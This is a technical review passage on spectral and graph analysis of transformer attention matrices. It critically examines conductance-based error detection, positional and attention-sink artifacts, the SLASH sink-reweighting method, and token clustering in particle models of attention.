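Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, prove that the direction of information flow can't be determined from the eigenvalues of the symmetrised attention matrix or from the singular values of the original matrix $M$, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $M^{\top}M$. Transposing $M$ reverses the flow, because the weight from token $i$ to token $j$ becomes the weight from $j$ to $i$. Both sets of values stay the same, so any measure computed from either set does too.

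The proof needs little more than the definitions. Symmetrising $M^{\top}$ gives the same matrix as symmetrising $M$. The singular values also stay the same, because $M^{\top}M$ and $MM^{\top}$ have the same eigenvalues. The paper illustrates the theorem with two tokens:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first matrix, the second token attends to the first, and in the second matrix the direction is reversed. Both matrices have singular values of 1 and 0, and symmetrisation turns both into the same single link of strength one half.

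This limit matters even in a decoder, where the causal mask ensures that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, because eigenvalues also ignore the order of the tokens. Suppose that in a text of four tokens, the last three all attend to the first, so information spreads from one token to three. In another text, the last token attends equally to the first three, which attend only to themselves, so information collects from three tokens into one. Without self-links, both graphs are stars with three equal links, and both normalised Laplacians have the eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 2.

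Dahlem and colleagues also measure the asymmetry of attention weights, using the antisymmetric share discussed earlier for query-key matrices. This share doesn't recover the direction either, since it is 0.71 for both of the two-token matrices above. A measure has to use the sign of the antisymmetric part to recover the direction.

The paper also lists LapEigvals among the measures that cannot detect direction, describing its graph as symmetrised. Binkowski and colleagues define it differently, using the attention each token receives. Transposing the three-token matrix changes their eigenvalues from about −0.35, −0.24 and 0 to 0, −0.23 and 0.24. The theorem applies to Noël's eigenvalues and to spectral clustering, which both start from a symmetrised matrix, but not to LapEigvals as published.

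### Conductance

Dahlem and colleagues base their own detector mainly on conductance. For a division of the graph into a set $S$ and the remaining tokens $R$, it is

$$\phi(S) = \frac{\mathrm{cut}(S,R)}{\min(\mathrm{vol}(S), \mathrm{vol}(R))},$$

which is the larger of the two fractions in the normalised cut. The conductance of the whole graph is the lowest value for any division. In the earlier example with items a1, b1, a2 and b2, the true grouping has the lowest value, 0.95/2.45 = 0.39.

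Finding the best division is NP-hard, but the Cheeger inequality relates conductance to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian:

$$\frac{\phi^2}{2} \le \lambda_2 \le 2\phi.$$

A small $\lambda_2$ thus guarantees that some division cuts relatively few links, but a larger value may constrain the conductance only loosely. In the four-item example, $\lambda_2$ is 0.749, which places the conductance anywhere between 0.37 and 1.22.

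A graph can have very low conductance without containing groups of similar tokens. If every token attends only to the $w$ most recent ones, dividing a text of $n$ tokens in the middle gives a conductance of at most $2w/n$. For a window of 10 tokens in a text of 1,000, that is 0.02, regardless of the text's content. If every token instead spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, every division into earlier and later text has a conductance of at least 0.2. Dahlem and colleagues derived both results for a version of the graph in which each token appears twice, once giving attention and once receiving it. They found a division into earlier and later text below this 0.2 bound in 18 to 19% of cases in GPT-2, 45 to 63% in Pythia-160M and 80 to 82% in the decoder of Flan-T5, where each case is one attention head applied to one text.

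### Length and the change of sign

The study recorded models' attention while they read right and wrong answers from three existing datasets, rather than answers they had written themselves. In HaluEval, wrong answers are usually longer than right ones, and length alone predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.74 on the medical dataset MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Any measure that changes with the size of the attention matrix can therefore predict errors through answer length.

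Dahlem and colleagues therefore sorted the answers into bins of similar length, removed any remaining linear relation between score and length within each bin, and averaged the AUROC over the bins. This lowered the AUROC by up to 0.28. The correction can't fully remove the effect of length on HaluEval, where nearly all short answers are right and nearly all long ones are wrong, so only answers of medium length allow a fair comparison.

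They summarise the remaining signal as an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.84, but that range covers only the better results. In their main comparison, which applies three connectivity measures to 15 combinations of model and dataset, 30 of the 45 values are below 0.62. On TruthfulQA, nearly all are between 0.53 and 0.60. The researchers also used the labels to decide whether a high or a low score indicated an error, so no value can fall below 0.5 and even a useless measure will tend to score slightly above it. In five newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of measure scored 0.66 to 0.79 on HaluEval. The measure of asymmetry mostly scored 0.53 to 0.63.

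In another control, the researchers compared each attention matrix with randomised versions that kept each token's total links but changed which tokens were linked. Measured relative to these versions, conductance predicted errors hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.51 to 0.57). Its signal therefore comes mostly from which tokens receive a lot of attention, rather than from clusters of tokens that attend to each other. The second singular value kept an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80, so it contains some information about how the links are arranged.

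The conductance signal has opposite signs on two of the datasets. On HaluEval, 47.5% of the wrong answers fall in the third of answers with the lowest conductance, while on MedHallu, 45.1% fall in the third with the highest. Dahlem and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of failure, one in which attention concentrates on too few tokens and one in which it spreads over too many. The explanation is plausible, but because it counts both low and high conductance as failures, it fits whichever sign a dataset shows. The correlation between length and error also changes sign, from +0.70 on HaluEval to −0.21 on MedHallu, so imperfect length control could contribute to the reversal. The sign of the conductance signal was the same across length bins for only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Using conductance as a detector therefore requires labelled examples from the same kind of text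 to determine which values are suspicious.

### Separable groups and their meaning

None of these studies compared its spectral numbers with known groups of tokens, and error detection is only indirect evidence about clusters. Mathematically, eigenvalues can indicate how easily a graph divides and into how many parts, but they don't show which tokens belong to each part, because renaming or reordering the tokens leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

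Suppose one head links the orange and white cats and dogs from the earlier example by colour, with strength 0.4 for the same colour and 0.05 otherwise, and another links them by species with the same strengths. Both graphs have the eigenvalues 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so no measure based on eigenvalues alone can distinguish the two heads. The Dirichlet energy may differ, since it also depends on the hidden states. It would be lower for the head whose links better match the distances between hidden states, but it would not show whether that head groups the animals by colour, species or position in the prompt. An analyst has to use the eigenvectors to find the groups, then compare them with labels for each of these properties.

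## Blocks produced by position, input order and attention sinks

Distance, punctuation, repeated tokens and attention sinks can create or distort blocks in an attention matrix. The third premise, that the groups follow content rather than position, therefore needs separate evidence.

### Distance between tokens

Suppose a list has 20 items in two groups of ten, and an attention head links each item equally strongly to the three items before it, whatever they contain. The graph of these links is easiest to cut in the middle, so spectral clustering separates the first ten items from the last ten. These clusters match the groups with 100% accuracy if the prompt lists one group and then the other, 50% if the groups alternate, and 59% on average if the order is random.

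Real models have heads of this kind. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched three models for heads that give an average of at least 10% of their attention to the token a fixed distance back. All three models had such heads for distances of zero to four tokens. When the researchers replaced the text with 6,000 random tokens, most of the heads kept more than half of their former weight at that distance, and many gave it even more.

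In these heads, the attention logit depends almost only on the distance between tokens, not on what the tokens are. Before the model adds position, the heads' queries, keys or both point in almost the same direction for every token. On average, that direction accounts for more than 90% of their total squared length. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, some of these heads are in layers 18 and 21 of 28, so positional heads don't occur only near the input.

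### Fast and slow rotation

The rotary position embedding in Llama and Qwen models splits each query and key into pairs of components and rotates the pairs at different speeds. Pair number $j$, counting from zero, turns by

$$\theta_j = b^{-2j/d}$$

radians per token, where $d$ is the number of components and $b$ is a fixed base. Llama 3.1 has $d = 128$ and $b = 500{,}000$. Its fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens, and its slowest needs about 2.6 million. The fast pairs therefore respond strongly to small differences in distance. Over a list of 500 tokens, the slowest pairs hardly rotate, so they compare queries and keys almost as if the model had no rotary embedding.

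Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Prism*, 2026) plotted the attention computed from each range of frequencies separately. The fast pairs produced slashes and the slow pairs produced vertical lines and blocks, so both kinds of pattern can occur within the same head. The evidence for this split is mainly visual, and the work was meant to speed up attention by skipping unimportant parts of the matrix. The "blocks" are areas of high attention in a long text, which the method processes in squares of 128 by 128 tokens, and nobody had labelled groups of items in the text.

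An analyst could nevertheless use the split to check blocks in lists by recomputing the attention weights without the fast pairs. If the blocks disappear, they probably depended on distance. Any that remain may still come from position, because hidden states can carry positional information from earlier layers. The slow pairs also produce the vertical lines characteristic of an attention sink.

### Punctuation and repeated tokens

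Attention depends on format as well as distance. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models a question and a series of documents. The question's tokens attended more to the first and last documents than to those in the middle. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]". The pattern apparently depended on the models treating the documents as a series, not just on position in the text. A control prompt for a list should therefore keep the original's brackets, commas and line breaks.

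Yi and colleagues also argue that position dominates attention in early layers and content dominates in later ones. They found that early-layer attention was the best guide to where to put the most important document in the prompt. However, the general claim depends on the assumption that attention divides into a positional part and a content part, and it has clear exceptions in the heads in layers 18 and 21 of Qwen.

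BERT does not fit a simple progression from position to content either. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* that attention in its middle layers was concentrated near the diagonal, where tokens attend to themselves and their neighbours. In the last layers, it was concentrated on full stops and commas.

The researchers then measured the dot product between a head's outputs for every pair of tokens. In the last layers, these products formed blocks bounded by the punctuation. These blocks are in the head's outputs rather than its attention weights, and they can form even when the words aren't similar. If every token in a sentence gives 90% of its attention to the same full stop, the head adds almost the same vector to all of them.

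One head in the last layer instead connected identical tokens across the whole text, such as two occurrences of "airport" 108 tokens apart. This is a shallow match of content. In a list of numbers, 3.01 shares its first digit with 3.99 but is much closer in value to 2.99. Comparing a head's links between these pairs would show whether it responds to the size of the numbers or only to the tokens that spell them.

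### Attention sinks

The softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to one, even when no token is relevant to the head. In most language models, much of the surplus attention goes to the first token, often a marker with no meaning of its own. The causal mask helps explain why. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first token, which never receives information from any other and is therefore a stable place to put unneeded attention.

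In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average across the layers, and 83% in one layer, according to measurements by Qiu and colleagues cited in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

Researchers disagree about what the sink does. According to the overview in *BOS Summary* (2026), some think it lets a head do nothing, which limits how much information tokens mix, while others think it carries global information that affects the output. On either account, the main problem for clustering is that a token that receives attention from every token is linked to every group.

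### What a sink does to the eigenvalues

Suppose $n$ items have affinity matrix $W$ and plain Laplacian $L$. If we add a sink before the list and every item gives it the same share $s$ of its attention, the links between items shrink to $(1-s)W$. The sink attends to none of the items, so symmetrisation gives each item a link of $s/2$ to the sink.

Let $f$ be an eigenvector of $L$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ that separates items. Its entries sum to zero, as they do for every eigenvector perpendicular to the constant one. Extend it by giving the sink the entry 0. In the row of item $i$, the new Laplacian then produces

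$$\frac{s}{2} f_i + (1-s)(Lf)_i = \left(\frac{s}{2} + (1-s)\lambda\right) f_i.$$

In the sink's row it produces $-\tfrac{s}{2}\sum_i f_i = 0$, which matches the sink's entry. The eigenvector has therefore stayed the same, and its eigenvalue is now

$$\lambda' = \frac{s}{2} + (1-s)\lambda = \frac{1}{2} + (1-s)\left(\lambda - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

The second form shows that every such eigenvalue moves towards one half and all gaps between them shrink by the factor $1-s$. With $s = 0.8$, eigenvalues of 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.46 and 0.50, so the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.04. An analyst using the eigengap to count groups would then see little reason to stop after the second eigenvalue. If the number of groups were already known, the analyst would still recover them, because the eigenvectors haven't changed. The smaller gap also doesn't make the eigenvectors more sensitive to noise in the links between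 items, since the sink shrinks that noise by the same factor.

Differences in the sink share do more damage because nothing shrinks them. Suppose the list is a1, b1, a2, b2, and that without a sink, links have strength 0.20 within a group, 0.10 within the same half of the list, and 0.05 otherwise. The eigenvalues that separate items are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.3 belongs to the true grouping. Now suppose a sink takes 80% of the attention of the last three items but only 60% of a1's. The first item could naturally differ in this way because it can attend only to the sink and itself. The links between items do not depend on a1's share, so they fall to a fifth of their strength, as before.

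The second eigenvector of the plain Laplacian now has these entries:

| a1 | b1 | a2 | b2 | sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.41 | −0.02 | −0.51 | −0.07 |

K-means puts a1 in its own group because a1 has the weakest tie to the sink and is therefore the easiest to cut off. The normalised Laplacian separates the a items from the b items better. Its second eigenvector has entries of 1.00 and 0.93 for the a items and −0.83 and −0.85 for the b items. Its eigengap is still small because a strong sink pushes the eigenvalues that separate items towards 1.

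Removing the sink's column before clustering avoids both problems. The number-list experiment removes the first token's column when it drops the instruction tokens, but a sink inside the list would remain. *Surgery* (2026) defines the sink as the token that receives the most attention, which is usually the first token but can be another, such as a bracket or comma.

Sinks also affect how much each head contributes to a layer's average. *Surgery* reports that in Llama3-8B-Instruct, the first head of layer 32 has a strong sink, while the first head of layer 1 has a weak one. If one head gives 90% of its attention to the sink and another gives 10%, the second contributes nine times as much to the links between other tokens. A layer's average can therefore mostly reflect the heads with the weakest sinks, even if a head with a strong sink separates the groups better. Dividing each head's rows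 by their total attention to non-sink tokens before averaging would give the heads equal influence, but it would also magnify the noise in heads that hardly attend to the list.

### Graphs written as text

In *SLASH the Sink* (ICML 2026), Liu, Lu and colleagues claim that language models reconstruct the structure of a graph in their attention and that the attention sink obscures it. They gave Llama and Qwen models graphs as lists of edges, with an edge from node 0 to node 3, for example, written as (0,3).

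Before looking at attention, the researchers sorted the edges by source node, so (0,1) (2,3) (0,3) became (0,1) (0,3) (2,3). They built a target matrix that marks two tokens as linked if they belong to edges with the same source node. Sorting makes each source's tokens contiguous, so the target is a sawtooth row of triangles along the diagonal. Some heads in intermediate layers of Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models had attention maps with this pattern.

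The target, which the study calls a token-level adjacency matrix, contains only part of the graph. It does not link the edges (0,3) and (2,3), even though they meet at node 3. A match with the target therefore shows that a head groups edges listed under the same source, but not that it reconstructs how the whole graph is connected.

Sorting also makes the target easy to match by distance alone. Liu and colleagues scored each head by keeping as many of its largest attention weights as the target has marked cells, smoothing the result, and checking how many fell inside the target. Suppose ten source nodes have three edges each, and every edge takes five tokens. For a head whose weights fall with distance, this method would keep a band about eight tokens wide. The band would cover 78% of the target and 3% of the other cells, so the head would score about 0.76 out of 1 even though its weights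 contain no information about the graph.

An appendix acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a map with large values mainly on the diagonal can score highly under a simpler measure of overlap. It gives this as a reason for keeping a fixed number of weights. But doing so discards the weights' sizes, so a head that attends almost entirely to the last two tokens can end up with the same wide band.

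Before scoring the heads, Liu and colleagues also filtered them by entropy, calculated from the singular values of each attention matrix. The entropy is highest when all singular values are equal, as in a matrix where every token attends only to itself, and low when one token receives nearly all the attention. The filter therefore favours local heads over heads with strong sinks.

Distance alone cannot explain the pattern, since a purely local head would produce a smooth band instead of separate teeth. The heads in the published maps must also detect where one source node's edges end and the next node's begin. The simplest explanation is that they respond to the repeated source number, since every edge from node 0 starts with the same token. That would be a response to content, but a duplicate-token head could produce it without representing the graph.

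### Moving attention from the sink

Liu and colleagues argue that the sink makes different nodes hard to tell apart. If every token gives the sink a share $s$ of its attention, the differences between a head's outputs are multiplied by $1-s$ and their Dirichlet energy by $(1-s)^2$. At $s = 0.8$, distances fall to 20% and the energy to 4%. However, all distances shrink by the same factor, so the closest tokens remain the closest. The argument also omits that the layer adds the head's output to the hidden state, which still distinguishes the tokens.

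Their remedy, SLASH, multiplies the sink's weight by a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and distributes the freed attention among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. If the sink's share is 0.8 and $\gamma = 0.5$, the sink keeps 0.4 and every other weight triples. The researchers applied this to whole layers containing the selected heads and chose $\gamma$ for each model and task using separate examples. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the change. The average covers all nine tasks in the benchmark.

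| Model | Average | Cycle | Connectivity | Bipartite | Topological sort | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.5 → 21.4 | 18.0 → 57.3 | 34.0 → 34.0 | 0.5 → 23.5 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 3.0 → 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 → 35.2 | 66.0 → 68.0 | 73.0 → 79.7 | 23.5 → 54.7 | 6.0 → 2.2 | 1.8 → 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.1 → 19.5 | 64.5 → 69.0 | 42.0 → 38.8 | 4.8 → 19.5 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 1.8 → 2.5 |
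| Qwen3-8B | 17.4 → 36.7 | 39.5 → 90.5 | 53.7 → 85.8 | 17.7 → 57.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.2 → 29.8 | 54.5 → 74.0 | 21.7 → 73.3 | 15.5 → 15.5 | 1.8 → 10.0 | 2.5 → 3.7 |

The average rose by 4 to 19 percentage points for all five models. For three models already fine-tuned on graph problems, it changed by half a point or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already adjusted attention in the same way.

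Most of the large gains are on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the graph contains a cycle. Performance on finding a shortest path, which requires following the edges, hardly improved. Some of the starting scores are also far below chance. An accuracy of 0.5% on a yes-or-no question suggests that the model seldom gave a usable answer, so part of the improvement may come from giving usable answers more often.

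The results on molecules raise the same concern. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No" to questions about a molecule written as a graph. On a set of molecules tested against HIV, three models scored exactly 93.2% both before and after the change, while a fourth scored 6.8%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if three models always gave one answer and the fourth always gave the other. When the question was whether a molecule can enter the brain, Qwen3-8B improved from 6.0% to 43.0%, but several other models also scored 43.0%, so this score may again come from a constant answer.

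Even if the gains are real, they would not show that the sawtooth pattern caused them. SLASH does not favour edges with the same source, because it raises every weight other than the sink's by the same factor. When the researchers changed only the heads they had selected for the pattern, the results were worse than when they changed whole layers. On cycles, Qwen3-8B fell from 39.5% to 14.3% with only the selected heads changed, but rose to 90.5% with whole layers changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing only the selected heads raised bipartite accuracy from 23.5% to 32.5%, while changing whole layers raised it to 54.7%. Qwen3-8B also improved from 51.3% to 61.3% on judging the sentiment of sentences, a task for which Liu and colleagues consider the graph irrelevant, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63.8% to 58.3%.

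### The unsorted lists

Liu and colleagues tested unsorted edges in the main experiments and in an appendix on fine-tuned models, and the gains remained. On cycles, SLASH raised Llama-3.1-8B from 56.5% to 66.8% and Qwen3-8B from 31.5% to 84.3%. They conclude that the selected heads do more than detect a pattern created by sorting.

This control measures only accuracy. It shows that weakening the sink also helps on unsorted lists, which is unsurprising because the change ignores edge order. There are no attention maps for unsorted lists, so it is unknown whether edges with the same source still attend to each other when other edges separate them. Sorting also helped the unmodified models. In this test, Llama-3.1-8B reached 66.3% on cycles with sorted edges, almost ten points more than without sorting.

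Other studies confirm that order matters when graphs are written as text. *GraphSOS* (2025) found that changing the order of nodes and edges changed the performance of every model it tested. In *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026), node order alone changed a language model's accuracy on the same graphs by up to 56.7 points. The effect depends on the task. For one model in *Lost in Serialization* (2025), accuracy at counting edges ranged from 50.7% to 97.0% across formats and orderings, while accuracy at checking whether a particular edge existed stayed at 98% or above.

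Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) controlled for position in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective* and reached a less favourable conclusion about attention than Liu and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to classify a node from its own content and that of its neighbours. They padded the inputs to a fixed length and shuffled the nodes so that prompt length and node position could not produce the pattern. Attention between nodes still followed their place in the list, rising sharply for the last ones, and did not favour the central node. The maps also contained sinks and a bright diagonal away from the main one, which the researchers couldn't explain with certainty.

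Guan, Wu and colleagues also scrambled the connections by swapping the neighbours of neighbours. Accuracy barely changed on two of four datasets (78.6% and 78.5% on one, 83.7% and 83.6% on the other). It fell from 44.9% to 39.8% on a third and from 80.9% to 79.2% on the fourth, where heavier scrambling lowered it to 57.8%. So the model used the connections on some datasets and probably relied mainly on the nodes' content on the others. The study does not directly refute the sawtooth finding, because its attention maps average over all heads and layers, which can hide a pattern confined to a few heads.

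### Controls that separate content from position

The most direct control is to shuffle the list several times and check whether the attention clusters keep the same items together. An analyst can also average the attention between each pair of items across all the orders. Over many random orders, every pair is equally far apart on average, so differences caused only by distance even out. Averaging over 25 independent orders reduces the random variation from position to about a fifth of its size in a single order. Each item in a pair comes first in about half of the orders, so shuffling also recovers attention in both directions despite the causal mask.

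Interleaving the groups is a stronger test for a single prompt because a head that attends to nearby items no longer has an advantage. Strict alternation is a poor choice, though, because in the order a, b, a, b, a head that attends two items back links only members of the same group and gets perfect accuracy without using content. An irregular order prevents this and lets the analyst compare pairs of items that are equally far apart, to check whether links are stronger within groups than between them at each distance.

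To get a baseline for the layout, one can follow Cheng and colleagues and replace the content of each item with random tokens, keeping the number of tokens, the punctuation and the instructions. Blocks that remain in the same place must come from the layout. However, random tokens are unusual input, and a model may attend differently when the content is meaningless. Swapping the contents of items from different groups, with everything else left in place, is closer to ordinary use.

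Matched random graphs test whether a result depends on which particular items are linked. Dahlem and colleagues randomised attention matrices in a way that kept each token's total links, which controls for sinks, but not the distances between linked tokens. For a list, the randomisation should exchange links only between pairs of items that are equally far apart, and should preserve each item's total as closely as possible. Clustering many of these random matrices shows how well clusters can match the labels through distance and sinks alone. If a head attends only by distance, the clusters from its real matrix would match the labels no better than those from the random matrices, even if the match were perfect.

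The decisive test for the sawtooth pattern is a list in which edges from the same source are far apart, with edges from other sources between them. The test could also give each occurrence of a source node a different name and state in the prompt which names are equivalent. If edges from the same source still attended to each other, neither distance nor repeated tokens could explain the pattern.

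## Clusters that form without learning

Every attention layer adds a weighted average of information from other tokens to each token's hidden state. This averaging makes the hidden states more alike, so tokens might form clusters even in an untrained network, and the attention between them might then show blocks. We need to rule this out to support the fourth premise, that the groups in attention come from training.

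### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Mathematicians study what attention does on its own by leaving out most of the transformer. Geshkovski and colleagues treated tokens as particles that move through space from layer to layer. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) reviews results on a later version in which the particles move on the surface of a sphere. The sphere represents normalisation, the step that rescales hidden states to a similar length, so that tokens differ mainly in direction.

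In this version, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and depth is a continuous time instead of a number of layers. If $x_i$ is the position of token $i$, its velocity is

$$\dot{x}_i = P_i\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}}{\sum_\ell e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_\ell}}.$$

The sum is the attention-weighted average of all tokens. The projection $P_i$ removes its component along $x_i$, which would move the token off the sphere. The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharp attention is. At $\beta = 0$, each token attends to all tokens equally, and at high values it attends almost only to the tokens most similar to it.

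Each token pulls every other token towards itself along the surface, and nothing in the equation pushes tokens apart. Nearby tokens get most of the weight, and their weights on each other rise as they get closer.

Rigollet points out that the same equation describes a version of mean-shift, an established clustering algorithm that moves each point towards the region where points are densest and groups the points that meet. Attention with identity weights is therefore itself a clustering algorithm.

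### Three tokens, two steps

A version with separate layers is easy to follow by hand. In each step, a token adds the attention-weighted average to its own vector, and normalisation rescales the result to length 1. In this example, three tokens start on a circle at angles of 0°, 40° and 160°, with $\beta = 3$.

The first token's dot products with the three tokens are 1, 0.77 and −0.94. Multiplying by 3 and applying the softmax gives weights of 0.667, 0.331 and 0.002. The weighted average of the three vectors is (0.919, 0.213), and adding the token's own vector, (1, 0), gives (1.919, 0.213). The first token's direction has therefore moved 6.3° towards the second token's.

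| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0° | 6.3° | 12.0° |
| Token 2 | 40° | 33.9° | 28.4° |
| Token 3 | 160° | 159.7° | 159.5° |
| Dot product of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Weight of token 1 on token 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Weight of token 3 on itself | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first two tokens quickly move closer together, while the third hardly moves. The attention matrix develops clearer blocks, one for the first two tokens and one for the third, even though no weights have been trained.

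After seven steps, the first two tokens are less than one degree apart. The third still attends to them a little and drifts towards them faster as the distance shrinks. All three are within one degree of each other after about 90 steps. With $\beta = 6$, the first two still meet within ten steps, but the third needs roughly 9,000 to join them.

### Long-lived clusters and collapse

The example illustrates the two main results on this model. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at a single point, whatever the value of $\beta$. Other arrangements, such as two groups at opposite ends of the sphere, can stay fixed, but almost any small disturbance makes the groups merge. Before this collapse, tokens that start in well-separated groups can spend a very long time in several clusters. Rigollet reports that these clusters form within a time proportional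 to $\beta$ and last for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. The clusters then merge one pair at a time, starting with the two closest.

A real network has a limited number of layers, so it might stop while the tokens are still in several clusters. How close the tokens get to merging depends partly on where the network applies normalisation. If all tokens start equally far apart, the distance between any two (1 minus their dot product) shrinks with depth $t$ like $e^{-2t}$ when normalisation follows attention, but only like $1/t^2$ when normalisation comes first, as in GPT and Llama models.

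Clusters can form even when the starting tokens contain no groups. Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, started a similar model from random vectors, with as many dimensions as tokens. When attention was diffuse, all tokens became nearly identical. Above a threshold of sharpness, one large cluster appeared alongside many tiny ones, and at still higher sharpness only tiny clusters remained. These clusters came from chance similarities between the random vectors. The number of clusters can also depend more on attention than on the data. In one analysis that Rigollet cites, tokens that start evenly spread form a number of clusters proportional to $\sqrt{\beta}$, so quadrupling the sharpness $\beta$ doubles the number of clusters.

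Geshkovski and colleagues prove that the original model, which has no normalisation, produces a different pattern when each token is a single number and the weights are positive. The attention matrix converges so that every token, with at most one exception, gives all its attention to one token, which can be itself. In most cases, these targets are the largest and smallest tokens. Tokens with the same target form a group, so the matrix has columns instead of blocks, though symmetrisation would still link a group's members through their shared target.

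These proofs cover a far simpler system than a language model, usually with one attention head, the same simple weights at every layer, no feed-forward layers and no causal mask. Whether tokens attract depends mostly on the value matrix. If it were minus the identity instead of the identity, each token on the sphere would move away from the average. A trained value matrix can attract along some directions and repel along others, so the collapse theorem does not apply to it. The proofs show that attention can create clusters without learning, but only experiments can measure how much this happens in real networks.

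### Trained and untrained networks

*Part 1*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares this theory with real networks. It is the first of about ten planned posts and is not peer reviewed. It covers four sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of ALBERT, an encoder that applies the same weights at every layer. The prompts include two unrelated sentences, an encyclopedia article, a letter from 1861, Python code, passages in French and mathematical formulas. A long row of full stops serves as a control.

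The main measure is the share of token pairs whose hidden states have a cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after rescaling both to length 1) above 0.9. In the particle model, this share eventually reaches 1. For two of the models, the post also includes tests of a copy with random weights.

| Network | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, trained, at its normal 12 layers | about 0 |
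| ALBERT-base, trained, run for many more layers | about 1.0 |
| ALBERT-base, untrained | 1.0 by about layer 3 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, trained, up to 48 layers | below about 0.30 |
| GPT-2 small, trained | about 0.87–0.97 |
| GPT-2 large and XL, trained | about 0.01–0.16 |
| GPT-2 large, untrained | about 0.75 |

In both direct comparisons, the untrained network's tokens are much more alike than the trained network's. The post concludes that the architecture clusters tokens by default and that training counteracts this. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but two pairs of networks are too few to establish a general rule. Trained GPT-2 small has a higher share than untrained GPT-2 large, but without an untrained copy of the small model, it is unclear whether training raised or lowered its share.

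The untrained networks may also not have formed clusters in any useful sense. Random weights typically produce small logits and therefore almost uniform attention, so every token receives nearly the same average. That average gives all hidden states a shared direction, which raises the cosine similarity of every pair. Gao and colleagues analyse hidden states of this kind:

$$x_i = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;u + \varepsilon\,\eta_i, \qquad x_i \cdot x_j = 1 - \varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon^2\,\eta_i \cdot \eta_j.$$

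Here $u$ is the shared direction, $\eta_i$ is the token's own direction, perpendicular to $u$, and all vectors have length 1. If $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and the tokens' own directions are perpendicular to one another, every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.91 and counts towards the share. With an identity query-key matrix, the shared part doesn't affect the attention weights, because it adds the same $1-\varepsilon^2$ to every score in a row and cancels in the softmax.

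Subtracting the average hidden state before computing the similarities would remove most of this effect, but *Part 1* uses uncentred vectors. Its second measure, effective rank, uses the entropy of the hidden states' singular values to estimate how many directions the states use. In untrained ALBERT, it falls to between 1.1 and 1.6. Effective rank has a similar weakness, because a strong shared direction or a few tokens with very long vectors also lower it.

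The post's third measure, the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN, finds regions where tokens are packed more densely than in their surroundings. A shared direction affects HDBSCAN less because it shrinks all distances by roughly the same factor. In untrained ALBERT, HDBSCAN finds many small, short-lived clusters and then a single cluster containing everything. In the trained version, it finds several lasting groups, which the post describes as semantically coherent. The post reports no accuracy against labelled groups, and it allows clusters of only two tokens, which can easily arise by chance.

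In ALBERT, whether tokens form one cluster or several is more informative than how similar they are, because a single cluster containing every token cannot produce blocks.

### Attraction and repulsion

The particle model also predicts that similarity, measured by summing $e^{\beta x_i \cdot x_j}$ over all pairs of tokens, never falls from one layer to the next, since tokens only attract each other. In every trained model, on every prompt and at every value of $\beta$, *Part 1* found at least one layer where the sum fell by more than 0.1%, although it rose over the whole network. Some pairs of tokens must therefore have moved apart in those layers.

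The post interprets these falls as repulsion that keeps the clusters of trained ALBERT from merging, but it did not test this by removing the supposed repulsion to see whether the clusters merged. Trained networks clearly depart from the simplified model, but the falls alone are not a sign of learning, because untrained GPT-2 large also showed them on most prompts. Only untrained ALBERT followed the prediction, and only at low values of $\beta$. The post attributes the falls in untrained GPT-2 to its different random matrices at each layer, which rotate the hidden states.

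Training does seem to affect the speed of collapse. ALBERT-base collapsed after about 24 layers, twice its normal depth, while ALBERT-xlarge had not collapsed after 48. The post attributes the difference to the largest eigenvalue of the trained value matrix, which is smaller in the larger model. That fits the theory's emphasis on the value matrix, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### Whether attention follows the clusters

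Clusters of hidden states differ from blocks in attention, and the fourth premise concerns the blocks. To compare them, *Part 1* alternately rescaled the rows and columns of each head's attention matrix until each summed to one. It then symmetrised the matrix and computed the normalised Laplacian's $\lambda_2$, which is low when attention splits easily into groups.

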